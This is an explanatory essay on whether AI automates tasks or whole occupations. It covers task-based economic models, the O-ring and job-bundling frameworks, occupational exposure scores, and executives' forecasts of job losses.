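# Does AI automate tasks or whole occupations? The economic evidence, and why firms often keep hiring

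## Tasks, jobs and occupations, and what an exposure score measures

Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do many of the tasks that make up office and professional jobs, and economists disagree about how this will affect employment. They have asked much the same question about looms, computers and industrial robots. It became urgent again after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to read, write and work through problems in words.

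Such models have since become good at whole assignments. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes GDPval, a test that OpenAI's economists built from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations important to the US economy. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote the tasks, which took about seven hours each to complete. In 83 per cent of comparisons on a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, as equal to or better than a professional's.

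Yet most firms that use AI keep hiring people. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, reviewed the US evidence in 2026 and judged it inconclusive. Payroll data showed falling employment among young workers in some occupations, but other data pointed the other way. Over three years, the mix of occupations had changed about as fast as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. The puzzle is why AI can do so many tasks while employment has so far shown so little clear change, and how long that can last.

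A task is a single unit of work, such as reviewing a contract or writing a test for a program. A job is the set of tasks that one employer pays one person to do, and an occupation is a category of similar jobs in official statistics, such as software developer. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up or do, while adoption is the actual use of AI by a firm or its workers. Exposure and adoption often differ. Brookings points to clerical and office administration occupations that rank high on exposure but low on current use.

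### The task framework

The practice of analysing work by task owes most to Autor, Levy and Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They wanted to know why firms that bought computers also hired more graduates, and they started with what computers do. They defined a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine, and so was much of the work of bookkeepers and telephone operators. Driving through city traffic and deciphering the handwriting on a cheque were nonroutine, because nobody could write down the rules people follow to do them.

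Their model is Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ × Nᵝ, where Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is nonroutine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1. Routine labour and computer capital add together, so a unit of computing can replace a unit of routine work, and when computers get cheaper, pay for routine work falls too. Their sum, in the bracket, multiplies nonroutine labour, so cheaper computing makes each hour of nonroutine work worth more. Economists call two inputs complements when better performance of one raises the value of the other. For example, a lawyer who can search past cases faster gives better advice.

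Autor and colleagues tested the model on US data for 1960 to 1998 and found that routine work declined from the 1970s onward, mainly in industries that were computerising fast. They estimated that the shift in tasks explained about 60 per cent of the rise in relative demand for college-educated workers after 1970. Almost half of that effect came from tasks changing within occupations, which a count of job titles would not show.

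Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later used the same framework to study how automation affects total demand for labour. They separate three effects, illustrated here by a hypothetical insurer that buys software to read claim forms. Displacement is a fall in demand for workers because machines have taken over some of their tasks. The clerks who read the forms now have less to do. The productivity effect is a rise in demand for workers because automation lowers costs. Claims become cheaper to handle, so the insurer lowers its premiums, sells more policies and needs more people for the work the software cannot do. Reinstatement is demand for workers from new tasks in which people have the advantage, such as auditing the software's decisions.

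The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) reports in *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* that automation always lowers labour's share of output. It also lowers demand for labour if displacement outweighs the effects that raise demand. Theory alone can't establish which is larger, so economists have to measure the net effect.

### From 47 per cent to 9 per cent

The best-known attempt at measurement, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), used the whole occupation as its unit. By then, software that learned patterns from data had begun to do tasks that Autor and colleagues had classed as nonroutine, such as driving. Frey and Osborne argued that machines could eventually do almost any task except those that need fine perception and handling of objects, creativity, or social intelligence.

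They and a group of machine-learning researchers read the descriptions of 70 occupations in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people in each occupation do. They marked an occupation as automatable only if they thought a machine could do all of its tasks. A statistical classifier then learned how those marks varied with nine traits in the database, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation, and estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 held 47 per cent of US employment. For the 632 occupations that the group had not marked, this result relies on similarity in the nine traits, without a direct check of the tasks.

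Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", but most of the extensive press coverage treated their number as a forecast of job losses. The estimate covered what might be technically possible over "perhaps a decade or two" and left out wages and regulation. They also noted that their method could not capture cases where automating some tasks frees a worker to do others.

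Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same occupational title often do different work. They instead estimated risk from the tasks that individual workers reported in PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills. They put 9 per cent of jobs at high risk of automation in the United States. The average across 21 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, was also 9 per cent, with Korea at 6 and Austria at 12. Even in occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated high-risk, many workers spent part of their time on tasks that machines did badly, such as dealing with people face to face.

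Changing the unit of analysis accounts for most of that fall. In a like-for-like comparison, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017), in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, found that the US figure dropped from 38 per cent to 9 once they took into account the variety of tasks within occupations. OECD researchers repeated the exercise for 32 countries and got about 14 per cent of jobs, or more than 66 million, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018).

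The lower figures are better estimates, but they are still estimates of technical potential. Arntz and colleagues warned against reading even 9 per cent as a forecast, since firms adopt technology slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and new technology also creates jobs. They changed the unit of analysis but otherwise built on Frey and Osborne's approach, which reflected a 2013 view of what machines could do, so their estimate does not account for language models.

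### How an exposure score works

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, started again with a more modest question. For each task in O\*NET they asked whether a language model, or software built on one, could cut the time a person needs by at least half without making the result worse. The database gave them 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, sorted the work into three classes:

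- E0, no exposure: the model saves little time or lowers the quality.
- E1, direct exposure: a plain chatbot is enough to halve the time.
- E2, indirect exposure: halving the time would take extra software around the model.

An occupation's score is an average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double. An E1 task counts in full and, in the main version, an E2 task counts for half. Suppose an occupation has ten tasks of equal weight, three of them E1, four E2 and three E0. Its score is (3 + 0.5 × 4) / 10, or 50 per cent. The score would be 30 per cent if E2 tasks counted for nothing, and 70 per cent if they counted in full.

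On the main version, about 80 per cent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 per cent of their tasks exposed, and about 19 per cent were in occupations with half or more exposed. How E2 tasks are counted matters as much here as in the invented example. By the human ratings, only 3 per cent of workers had over half of their tasks exposed to language models alone, but the share rose to as many as 49 per cent when every plausible tool built around the models was included. Better-paid occupations tended to score higher, the reverse of what Frey and Osborne had found for automation risk.

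Eloundou and colleagues said explicitly that exposure covers both tools that help workers and tools that replace them. Readers often overlook this. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas writes that people who hear that a job is "80% exposed" picture 80 per cent of it disappearing. His example is a ranking of occupations that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made as a weekend project. It spread online as a list of doomed jobs, although Karpathy's site warned against reading it that way.

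Much later research still relies on the 2023 scores. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) trace their use in studies by universities, governments and AI companies, including studies of Danish and British employment for which researchers first had to translate the American categories. They also report a replication in which three newer models applied the same rules to the same kind of data, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models. The models' scores differed most for supervisors and for occupations that mix mental and physical work, and least for work that was purely physical or purely a matter of language.

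A newer index, from Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi's *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), has the same difficulty. They had seven models rate the tasks again, then adjusted the results using records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Their adjusted index counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores do when E2 tasks get half weight, but more when only direct exposure counts. They argue that no data can settle how much weight to give software that nobody has built yet.

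Anthropic's usage records also show that adoption is far behind exposure. Only 7.6 per cent of the matched tasks had a positive score on Anthropic's measure of use. That figure understates AI use at work because it leaves out tasks that appear only rarely and the use of other companies' products. Even so, it seems safer to use exposure scores to sort occupations into more and less exposed groups than to treat any single percentage as the share of work that AI will take over.

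### Why the same score can mean fewer workers or more

A firm might have 40 people doing the same ten-task job, each spending four hours a week on each task. Five of the tasks are exposed, and AI halves the time they take. This saves each person ten hours in a forty-hour week, so 30 people can now produce what 40 did. If lower prices bring in a third more business, the firm needs all 40 again. If business grows by 60 per cent, it needs 48. Half of the job's tasks are exposed whether the firm needs 30, 40 or 48 people.

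The arithmetic assumes that the firm can separate the tasks cleanly and pool the spare hours to employ ten fewer people, but tasks are often hard to separate. A worker with fewer tasks may do the remaining ones better, which is the idea behind the O-ring model. One of the remaining tasks may also be a bottleneck that limits total output however fast the others become. Imas compares a management consultant, whose research, analysis and client meetings depend on one another, with a long-haul truck driver, whose job is mostly driving. The consultant has the higher exposure score, but Imas thinks the driver's job is at greater risk, because a firm that automates driving can save the whole wage.

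That reasoning depends on a person being needed to coordinate the tasks. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, doubt this for AI agents, systems that receive a goal, plan the steps, use software tools and check their own output. They imagine an agent that closes a company's monthly books at 80 per cent of a bookkeeper's quality, with one human reviewer catching the errors of fifty such agents. The firm would then have little reason to keep its bookkeepers for the other 20 per cent. The numbers are hypothetical, but the example shows a real weakness in task-by-task scoring, because AI may be able to do the coordination too.

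The example also assumed how much business would grow, but that depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. At a lower price, customers may want far more software but hardly any more tax returns. The 40 workers are also unaffected until the firm adopts the tool and reorganises work around it, which may take years. Tawil traces most of the public disagreement to the pace of AI progress and adoption and to the strength of job creation. How tasks depend on one another gets less attention there, though it determines whether saving time on some tasks lets a firm do the same work with fewer people.

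In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), replies that lawyers in that position might do more and better work at a lower price, or that there might be less legal work, shared among fewer lawyers.

There are three competing views of what happens to jobs when AI takes over some of their tasks. The first is that the jobs survive, because the remaining tasks still need a person and often become more valuable. The second is that this protection is temporary, and workers are displaced once AI can do the last tasks that needed a person. The third is that organisations change more slowly than AI models improve, so employment today reflects established ways of working more than what AI can do.

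## The view that partly automated jobs keep their workers

Customers usually pay for a finished piece of work, and a fault in one part can spoil the rest. A contract with one bad clause may be worth very little, even if the lawyer drafted the other clauses well. If most jobs are like that, a firm that automates half of a job still needs someone for the other half, and that person's work may become more valuable. Economists have recently built two models of this, one of how the quality of each task affects the value of the others, and one of what it costs to split a job between a person and a machine.

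### How tasks multiply

The first model goes back to Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Kremer modelled production as many steps whose quality is multiplied together instead of added. If each of ten steps goes right 99 per cent of the time, the product works about 90 per cent of the time. If each step goes right 95 per cent of the time, that falls to about 60 per cent. Slightly better workers are therefore much more productive when they work with others as good as themselves. Kremer used this to help explain why output per worker differs so much between rich and poor countries.

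David Autor applied the idea to automation in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes. He wrote that when machines make some steps "more reliable, cheaper, or faster", the remaining human steps become more valuable.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, turned this into a model of a single job. A worker divides h hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task is the worker's productivity, a, times the hours spent on it. Output is the product of all n qualities. Because the tasks are alike, output is highest when the worker spends h/n hours on each. Every task then has quality ah/n, and output is (ah/n)ⁿ.

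The firm can also rent a machine for any of the tasks. In Imas's account of the model, each machine does its task at a fixed quality, here called q, for a fixed rent. If the firm automates k tasks, the worker can spend h/(n − k) hours on each remaining task. Output becomes qᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

In a job with ten tasks and ten hours, where a equals 1, each task at first gets an hour and has quality 1, so output is 1. If the firm automates five tasks with machines of quality q, the worker can spend two hours on each of the other five, which raises their quality to 2. Output is then 2⁵ × q⁵, or 32q⁵, which is more than 1 whenever q is above 0.5. The firm can gain from machines that are little more than half as good as the worker was, because the worker now does the remaining tasks twice as well. This improvement in the remaining tasks is called the focus effect.

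| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output if q = 1 | Output rises if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 39.1 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 37.0 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 0.77 |
| 10 | – | 1 | 1.00 |

With machines of quality 1, output peaks at about 39 times the original when the firm has automated six tasks, and then falls. With six automated, the worker does each of the four remaining tasks at quality 2.5. Automating one more lowers that task's quality from 2.5 to 1, which divides output by 2.5. The time this frees raises the other three tasks to quality 3.3, which multiplies output by only 2.4. At nine automated tasks, output is still ten times the original.

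If machines did all ten tasks, output would return to 1. Ignoring wages and rents, the firm gains from automating the last task only if a machine does it better than a person who spends all ten hours on it. In this example, the machine would have to be ten times as good as the worker originally was.

That result depends on quality having no upper limit, and Imas's account of the model includes none. Kremer treated quality as roughly the chance of getting a step right, which can't go above 1. If that limit applied here too, the worker would have started at 1. Extra hours wouldn't improve the work, and machines of quality 1 could take over all ten tasks with no loss of output. A limit is realistic for entering an invoice, which is either correct or not, but a legal strategy can nearly always be improved. The focus effect should therefore be largest in jobs where people rarely have time to do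 the work as well as they could.

### Why firms may automate several tasks at once

Because each machine must be rented, a firm can lose money by automating a few tasks but profit by automating more. Suppose machines have quality 1 and each costs five units of output to rent. One machine would add only 1.6 units. Three would add about 11 and cost 15, but six would add 38 and cost 30. A firm that considered the tasks one at a time would automate none of them, even though automating six together would be profitable.

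Gradual technological progress can then cause sudden changes in how firms work. At the same rent, the firm would automate nothing with machines of quality 0.95, but five tasks at once with machines of quality 0.96. Gans and Goldfarb conclude more generally that automating one task changes the return to automating the next, so firms may have to adopt several tools together even when the tools improve smoothly.

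Other models produce the same lumps for different reasons. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) attributes them to the order of the steps in a workflow, since AI saves more when it can do several steps in a row. *Workflows and Automation* attributes them to learning. Doing one task makes a person better at related ones, so workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, and automating the first few tasks adds little or nothing to output. For example, an accountant might keep reconciling some accounts by hand because she learns from it what to ask the client.

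Feigenbaum and Gross studied how automatic switching replaced operators in telephone exchanges. For a long time it was profitable only in larger markets, but it spread as the equipment improved and service areas grew. They concluded that a single task can delay automation if it interacts with many others. If so, a few years of little change is weak evidence that a job is safe.

### Jobs that are cheap or costly to split

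Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, model a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. The firm can keep the job whole, with AI assisting the worker on that task, or split it, so that AI does the task alone and the worker does only the other one. Splitting saves working time, but someone then has to coordinate the two parts. A job is a weak bundle if separating its tasks costs the firm little and a strong bundle if it costs the firm a lot.

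Suppose that a customer complaint takes an hour of reading records and an hour of talking to the customer, and that the worker earns $50 an hour. With AI as an assistant, the reading takes half an hour and the complaint costs $75 in wages. If AI does all the reading, the wage cost falls to $50, plus the time the worker needs to catch up on what the AI found. If catching up takes ten minutes, the firm saves money by splitting the job. If it takes forty, the firm does better to keep the job whole. (The example ignores the price of the AI, and the numbers are invented.)

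Garicano, in *The task is not the job*, describes two drawbacks of splitting a job between AI and a person. One is liability, because if AI drafts a document and a person signs it, clients will still want to know who is responsible for a mistake. An accountant, for example, signs an audit that banks and regulators rely on, and she is legally exposed if it is wrong. The other drawback arises when doing one task helps a worker do another better. Radiologists, for example, interpret a scan more accurately if they have also met the patient and studied the case history.

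The third cost arises because tasks share context and nobody knows in advance which of them a customer will need. A routine call about a fault may turn into a much harder problem with the customer's account, and whoever takes over has to find out what has already happened. Wu spent time at a customer service company in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years but still needed people to notice what customers were not saying openly. A senior manager said that separating this work from the routine work would mean switching constantly between AI and staff, and that "the coordination cost would be too high".

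The predictions for pay and employment depend on whether the bundle is weak or strong. In a weak bundle, the worker's role narrows, along with their share of what the customer pays. Employment falls if lower prices bring in too few extra sales to keep everyone busy. In a strong bundle, the worker still sells the whole service, does it better with AI and keeps the larger share of the revenue.

A strong bundle protects the job more reliably than the number of people who hold it. In the complaint example, a worker with an AI assistant handles each case in an hour and a half instead of two hours. Unless the firm has more complaints to handle, it needs a quarter fewer workers, even though it hasn't split up the job. If AI improves the service without saving time, the firm doesn't need fewer workers.

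Garicano's best example is the American travel agent. Booking flights and comparing hotel prices were easy to separate from the rest of the job, and employment is now more than 60 per cent below its peak during the dot-com boom. The agents who remained moved towards expensive, personalised trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. Garicano concludes that technology took the weak part of the job and left the strong part. The figures fit that conclusion, but average earnings at travel agencies would also have risen if the lowest-paid agents had left.

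He also compares accountants with bookkeeping clerks. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of accountants and auditors to grow by 5 per cent through 2034 and the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall by 6 per cent. These are projections, so they can't confirm the model, but actual employment figures could later show that it is wrong.

### What the models imply for exposure scores

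In the O-ring example, the worker produces most when machines do six of the ten tasks, and the firm would lose most by removing the worker at that point. An average exposure score would instead imply that the job becomes steadily riskier as machines take on more of it. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such scores overstate displacement when tasks are complements.

The scores also leave out the cost of splitting a job. An accountant and a bookkeeping clerk could have the same share of exposed tasks but very different prospects, because the clerk's tasks are easier to hand over. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know which tasks have to stay with the same person, but a list of tasks doesn't record that.

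Exposure scores do not always exaggerate, however. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models a labour market in which a job's wage depends on its most expert task. Having an expert do simpler tasks as well uses up expensive time, but anyone else given those tasks has to reconstruct the earlier work. If a machine takes over a simple task and running the machine requires the expert's context, the expert's job can grow to include that task. The less expert job that used to cover it may then disappear.

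A senior lawyer, for instance, might review documents with AI instead of sending them to a junior colleague. The senior lawyer's job is a strong bundle and survives, which is part of the reason the junior job disappears. Neither a single exposure score for lawyers nor a claim that strong bundles protect the whole profession would account for this.

### Do tasks really multiply?

The large numbers in the O-ring example come from multiplying the qualities of the tasks. When five tasks are automated at quality 1 and the worker does the other five at quality 2, multiplying makes output 32 times the original. With the same hours and machines, adding the qualities raises output by half, from 10 to 15, and output doesn't change if it depends only on the worst task, because the automated tasks are still at quality 1.

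The assumption that task qualities multiply is also more forgiving than the O-ring story, because it lets excellent work on one task make up for mediocre work on another. Nothing the other engineers did could have made up for the failed seal on Challenger. Few real jobs will fit the formula closely, so the 32-fold gain is best read as an illustration of the mechanism.

If the task done worst limits total output, people can still be hard to replace, but the economy gains much less from automation. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a calculation by economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti for an economy in which such weak links dominate. Software makes up about 2 per cent of GDP, and GDP would rise by only about 2 per cent even if AI made the software sector infinitely productive.

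Autor also asks whether anyone would miss us if we stopped working. They would as long as some tasks need people, and the value of labour then grows with output. Once machines can do every task, human work only adds to what machines produce, so an hour of labour is worth only the computing it saves, however rich the economy becomes.

Direct evidence on the focus effect is limited. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scanned purchases and collected payment. When they scanned faster, they took longer over the payments. The researchers rotated them between this job and one that relieved them of one of the two tasks. With only one task to do, cashiers put more effort into it and became more productive. This supports the idea that people redirect their effort when a machine takes over part of a job. It doesn't show that the quality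 of the two tasks multiplies, and a shop with faster cashiers may need fewer of them.

Whether tasks are complements may also depend on how much the employer knows about its workers' preferences. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) models workers who know which tasks they prefer and a firm that does not. When this gap in knowledge is small, tasks are substitutes, so automating one makes the others cheaper to perform and reduces the surplus that workers generate. When the gap is large, tasks can become complements. Automation could therefore have different results at two firms with the same tasks.

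The focus effect also assumes that workers spend their freed time where it adds most to output. They may prefer to spend it on tasks they enjoy, such as perfecting a tool that nobody requested. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans studies O-ring jobs in which the firm can pay for a minimum amount of time on each task but can't stop workers from adding more. This gives the firm another reason to automate the enjoyable tasks, because workers would otherwise spend too long on them.

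### Can a machine take over the context or the liability?

Splitting a job creates several problems, and the loss of shared context looks the easiest for AI to reduce. In the complaint example, the firm kept the job whole because the worker needed forty minutes to catch up. If AI could write a good enough summary to cut that to ten, the firm would split the job, even if the AI had become no better at talking to customers. Gans's work on task bundling similarly finds that AI can change which tasks are grouped into a job without automating any of them, just by reducing the loss of context between workers.

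In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano described unbundling, more than automation itself, as the real threat to workers. If coordination becomes cheaper, AI takes over more of a job's tasks and leaves little for the worker. More people can do what is left, so pay falls. He also said there is little good research on which bundles of tasks will survive.

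The lack of a separate measure of what it costs to split a job is a serious gap, because economists may then call a bundle strong simply because the job still exists. Unpredictable work alone does not protect a job. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy reports Garicano as saying that a receptionist deals with a different request from every visitor and may still lose the job to a kiosk, because most of the requests are easy.

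Liability should be harder to hand over to AI, since it depends on law as well as technology. Garicano notes that nobody can sue an AI agent, and that the institutions that make people accountable, such as professional licensing and courts that can compel testimony, took centuries to build. For now, a person has to answer for the decision, though he accepts that AI could in principle acquire similar standing.

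But one person can be responsible for a great deal of work. In the bookkeeping example from Gupta and Kumar, a single reviewer checked the output of fifty AI agents. A rule that a qualified person must sign the accounts would protect the reviewer's job but not the other bookkeepers' jobs. A company might also accept the liability itself, as manufacturers do for faulty products, and buy insurance against mistakes. Liability protects most jobs only where the person who signs has to do much of the work, or check it so closely that checking takes nearly as long as doing it.

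In *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), Garicano argues that as long as AI is not autonomous, liability and the variety of real cases keep a person in the job and income flowing to labour. How long that lasts depends on how well AI can work alone on the cases that people now handle.

### Who gets the gain?

Workers can keep their jobs and become more productive without earning more. Imas expects that wages will typically rise when a worker contributes more to output. But if every competitor can buy the same tools, much of the gain may go to customers through lower prices. Coy recounts how a graduate student told Garicano that, with AI, she could finish a PhD in ten days instead of four years. He replied that everyone else could too, so a thesis of that standard would be worth less than before.

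A worker's pay also depends on how good they are at the tasks that remain. Freund and Mann, in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model workers whose skills vary from task to task. When a machine takes over one task, the others matter more, so two people in the same occupation can see their wages move in opposite directions. An analyst valued for fast modelling may earn less while a colleague who is good with clients earns more.

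Autor contrasts accounting, where technology removes supporting tasks but leaves the expert work, with ride-hailing, where it removes the need for expertise but may still leave work for drivers. Gans, drawing on work by Autor and Neil Thompson, explains why wages and employment can then move in opposite directions. If AI removes the easier tasks, fewer people qualify for the job, so wages can rise while employment falls. Removing the hardest tasks lets more people do the job, so employment can rise even as wages fall.

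Employers and workers also have to agree on how to divide the gain. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) model the contracts firms use to motivate their staff and find that AI can lower wages, leave workers worse off and even reduce profits. Workers who can start using AI without the firm's agreement may do so even when it leaves both sides worse off.

The possibility of automation can hold wages down before a firm automates any work. *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2024) presents a model in which the threat to automate is stronger when the economy is doing well, so wages rise less than they otherwise would. Gans sees a similar tension in O-ring jobs. Better machines make the remaining worker more valuable as long as the firm needs a person for some of the tasks. Once full automation becomes a credible alternative, the firm has less to lose if the worker leaves,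 and the effect on wages is harder to predict.

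## The view that jobs disappear once the last tasks are automated

People who expect AI to cause large job losses can accept that partial automation often makes the remaining workers more valuable. They think this lasts in each job only until AI can do the rest of the tasks.

Dario Amodei makes this argument in a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He said AI is currently making people more productive, but "that's the usual hump". Once machines do 90 per cent of a job, workers get far more done in the remaining 10 per cent, but the automated share "eventually [...] gets close to 100%", and then someone has to find the workers other work. He thought Anthropic was starting to see this among its own software engineers. AI wrote nearly all of their code and still made them more productive, but for some people it might already be better "for the AI to just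 do the thing".

Tawil breaks the argument that AI will cause mass unemployment into three premises: within about a decade, AI will be able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions; employers will adopt it quickly and lay off large numbers of people; and new jobs will not make up for the ones lost. Mass unemployment requires all three. For example, if AI could do a whole job but firms took twenty years to automate it, many of the workers would have retired by then.

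No occupation seems to have had all its tasks automated yet. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found none in the O\*NET database for which Claude handles every task, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (2026). McCrory uses this to explain why AI has not raised unemployment, and he doesn't expect it to do so noticeably within a year. But if jobs disappear only when the last task is automated, Amodei's argument also implies little displacement for now. Low unemployment today therefore doesn't show which of them is right about later years.

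### What Amodei and Altman have predicted

Amodei gave his best-known forecast in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025). He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. People were then using AI mainly to help with their work, but he expected companies to move towards having AI do the work, perhaps within two years.

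In January 2026 he wrote that AI would "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. That is a weaker claim, because a disrupted job can survive. He also thought that AI more capable than everyone might be only one or two years away, so he was allowing for a delay between AI becoming that capable and its effects on jobs.

By May Amodei sounded more hopeful, with his remark about everyone doing the last 10 per cent of the job. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that lasting job losses "may be an intrinsic property of the technology". The dates suggest that his view was steadier than the retreat and new escalation Lichtenberg describes. A photograph with Lichtenberg's article shows Amodei giving the Bloomberg interview on 30 April, five days before the hopeful remark. In that interview he had already called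 partial automation a hump, and he said that his 2025 figure had only ever indicated an order of magnitude and that he was about as worried as before.

Anthropic has since published three scenarios for the US job market. Jassem (2026) leads with the possible loss of a fifth of white-collar jobs within four years. That figure isn't directly comparable with the figure of half of entry-level jobs, because it covers all white-collar jobs, including senior ones.

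Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has changed his mind more clearly. In June 2025 he said that "a lot of jobs will go away", although he expected people to find new things to do. In May 2026 he told a Sydney conference that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026). He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then.

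Part of Altman's reason was personal. He had let AI answer his messages and email, then went back to writing them himself because he cared about dealing with people (Rogelberg, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*, 2026). He added that the risk might still materialise. In the same week, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah warned of "a real possibility" of displacement "at very large scale" (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*, 2026).

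None of this is strong evidence. These people know what is coming from their own laboratories, but they have no special knowledge of how firms hire, and they have products to sell. Rogelberg notes that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public when their leaders became more reassuring. US unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June 2026, so the fastest version of the forecast was wrong, but the slowest runs until May 2030.

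### Why the last task may be worth the most

This kind of forecast depends on firms having a reason to automate a whole job instead of stopping at the easy parts. Imas argues that automating the last task lets a firm save its workers' wages. Suppose it costs $10 million to automate a task, including the software, training and connecting it to everything else. The firm has to keep its workers if 19 other tasks still need a person, but it can stop paying them if this is the only task left.

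Automating a job's last task can save a firm far more than automating an earlier one. Suppose a firm has 100 people in the same job, each paid $80,000 a year, and automating a task costs $10 million. Automating their last task saves $8 million a year, so the firm recovers its money in 15 months. Automating one of twenty equal tasks saves 5 per cent of their time, worth at most $400,000 a year, so the firm would need at least 25 years.

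But this assumes that all 100 people are still there when the firm gets to the last task. If the firm had cut staff each time it automated a task, only five people would remain, and automating their task would save the same $400,000 as automating any other. The incentive to automate the last task is strongest where the firm could not shrink its workforce along the way. This is often the case with strong bundles, which protect workers while automation is partial but also make automating the last task more profitable. However, someone who does only the last task may do it much better than before, as in the O-ring model, and a machine would have to match that improved performance.

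Jobs with few tasks are closer to full automation. This is why Imas thinks truck drivers are at greater risk than consultants, and he worries about warehouse workers for the same reason. About 3 million Americans drive trucks for a living, and companies such as Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run autonomous trucks on limited routes. Many warehouse jobs consist mainly of picking, packing or moving pallets. Some warehouses outside the United States already run around the clock with very few people.

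Amodei worries about a different group, office workers early in their careers. The two lists are compatible if junior office jobs also consist of only a few tasks. For example, a first-year lawyer who spends most of the week reviewing documents may have a range of tasks closer to a truck driver's than to that of a partner in the same firm.

A reader commenting on Imas's essay argues that if the return comes only when the last task is automated, a firm has no reason to invest until tools developed elsewhere can do 19 of a job's 20 tasks. The firm then automates the last one, and the job disappears almost overnight. The commenter tells office workers that "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". In that case, rising pay would not mean that a job was safe, and workers would get little warning from employment figures.

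It is less clear how abrupt this would be across a whole occupation. Firms pay different wages and have different systems, so they would replace workers at different times. In May 2025 Axios described a consensus that the change would come "gradually and then suddenly, perhaps next year". By the middle of 2026 the sudden change had not happened.

### Occupations that machines have eliminated

Telephone operators show that a job can vanish quickly in one place but slowly across a country. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, installed automatic switching in over half of its network, one city at a time. Feigenbaum and Gross found that this eliminated most of the operator jobs held by young women. Ten years later, women who had been operators when their exchange switched over were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid work or out of work.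 The next generation of young women was no less likely to be employed, because offices and restaurants were hiring more of them.

Complete disappearance is much rarer. James Bessen's *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016) traced what had happened by 2010 to the roughly 270 occupations listed in the 1950 US census. Some, such as boarding-house keepers, had disappeared because people no longer wanted the service, and others, such as telegraph operators, because the technology was obsolete. Bessen attributed only one disappearance, that of lift operators, mainly to automation. Lift operators drove the lift, stopped it level with the floor and worked the doors. Once the controls could do all of that, no task still needed a person, much as Imas would expect of a job with so few tasks.

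In Bessen's count, an occupation survives even if it has lost nearly all of its workers. Telephone operators, for example, still had their own category in 2010. Tawil gives the older example of hand-weavers, whose wages and employment fell sharply after the mechanised loom spread in the early nineteenth century. Thousands of them lost their livelihoods, even though a few hand-weavers remained.

The count is also hard to use as a forecast. From 1950 to 2010 machines could do only a fairly narrow range of tasks, so almost every occupation kept some that they couldn't do. The period provides good evidence that jobs survive partial automation, but very little about what happens when a machine can do everything in the job, because that had hardly ever been possible.

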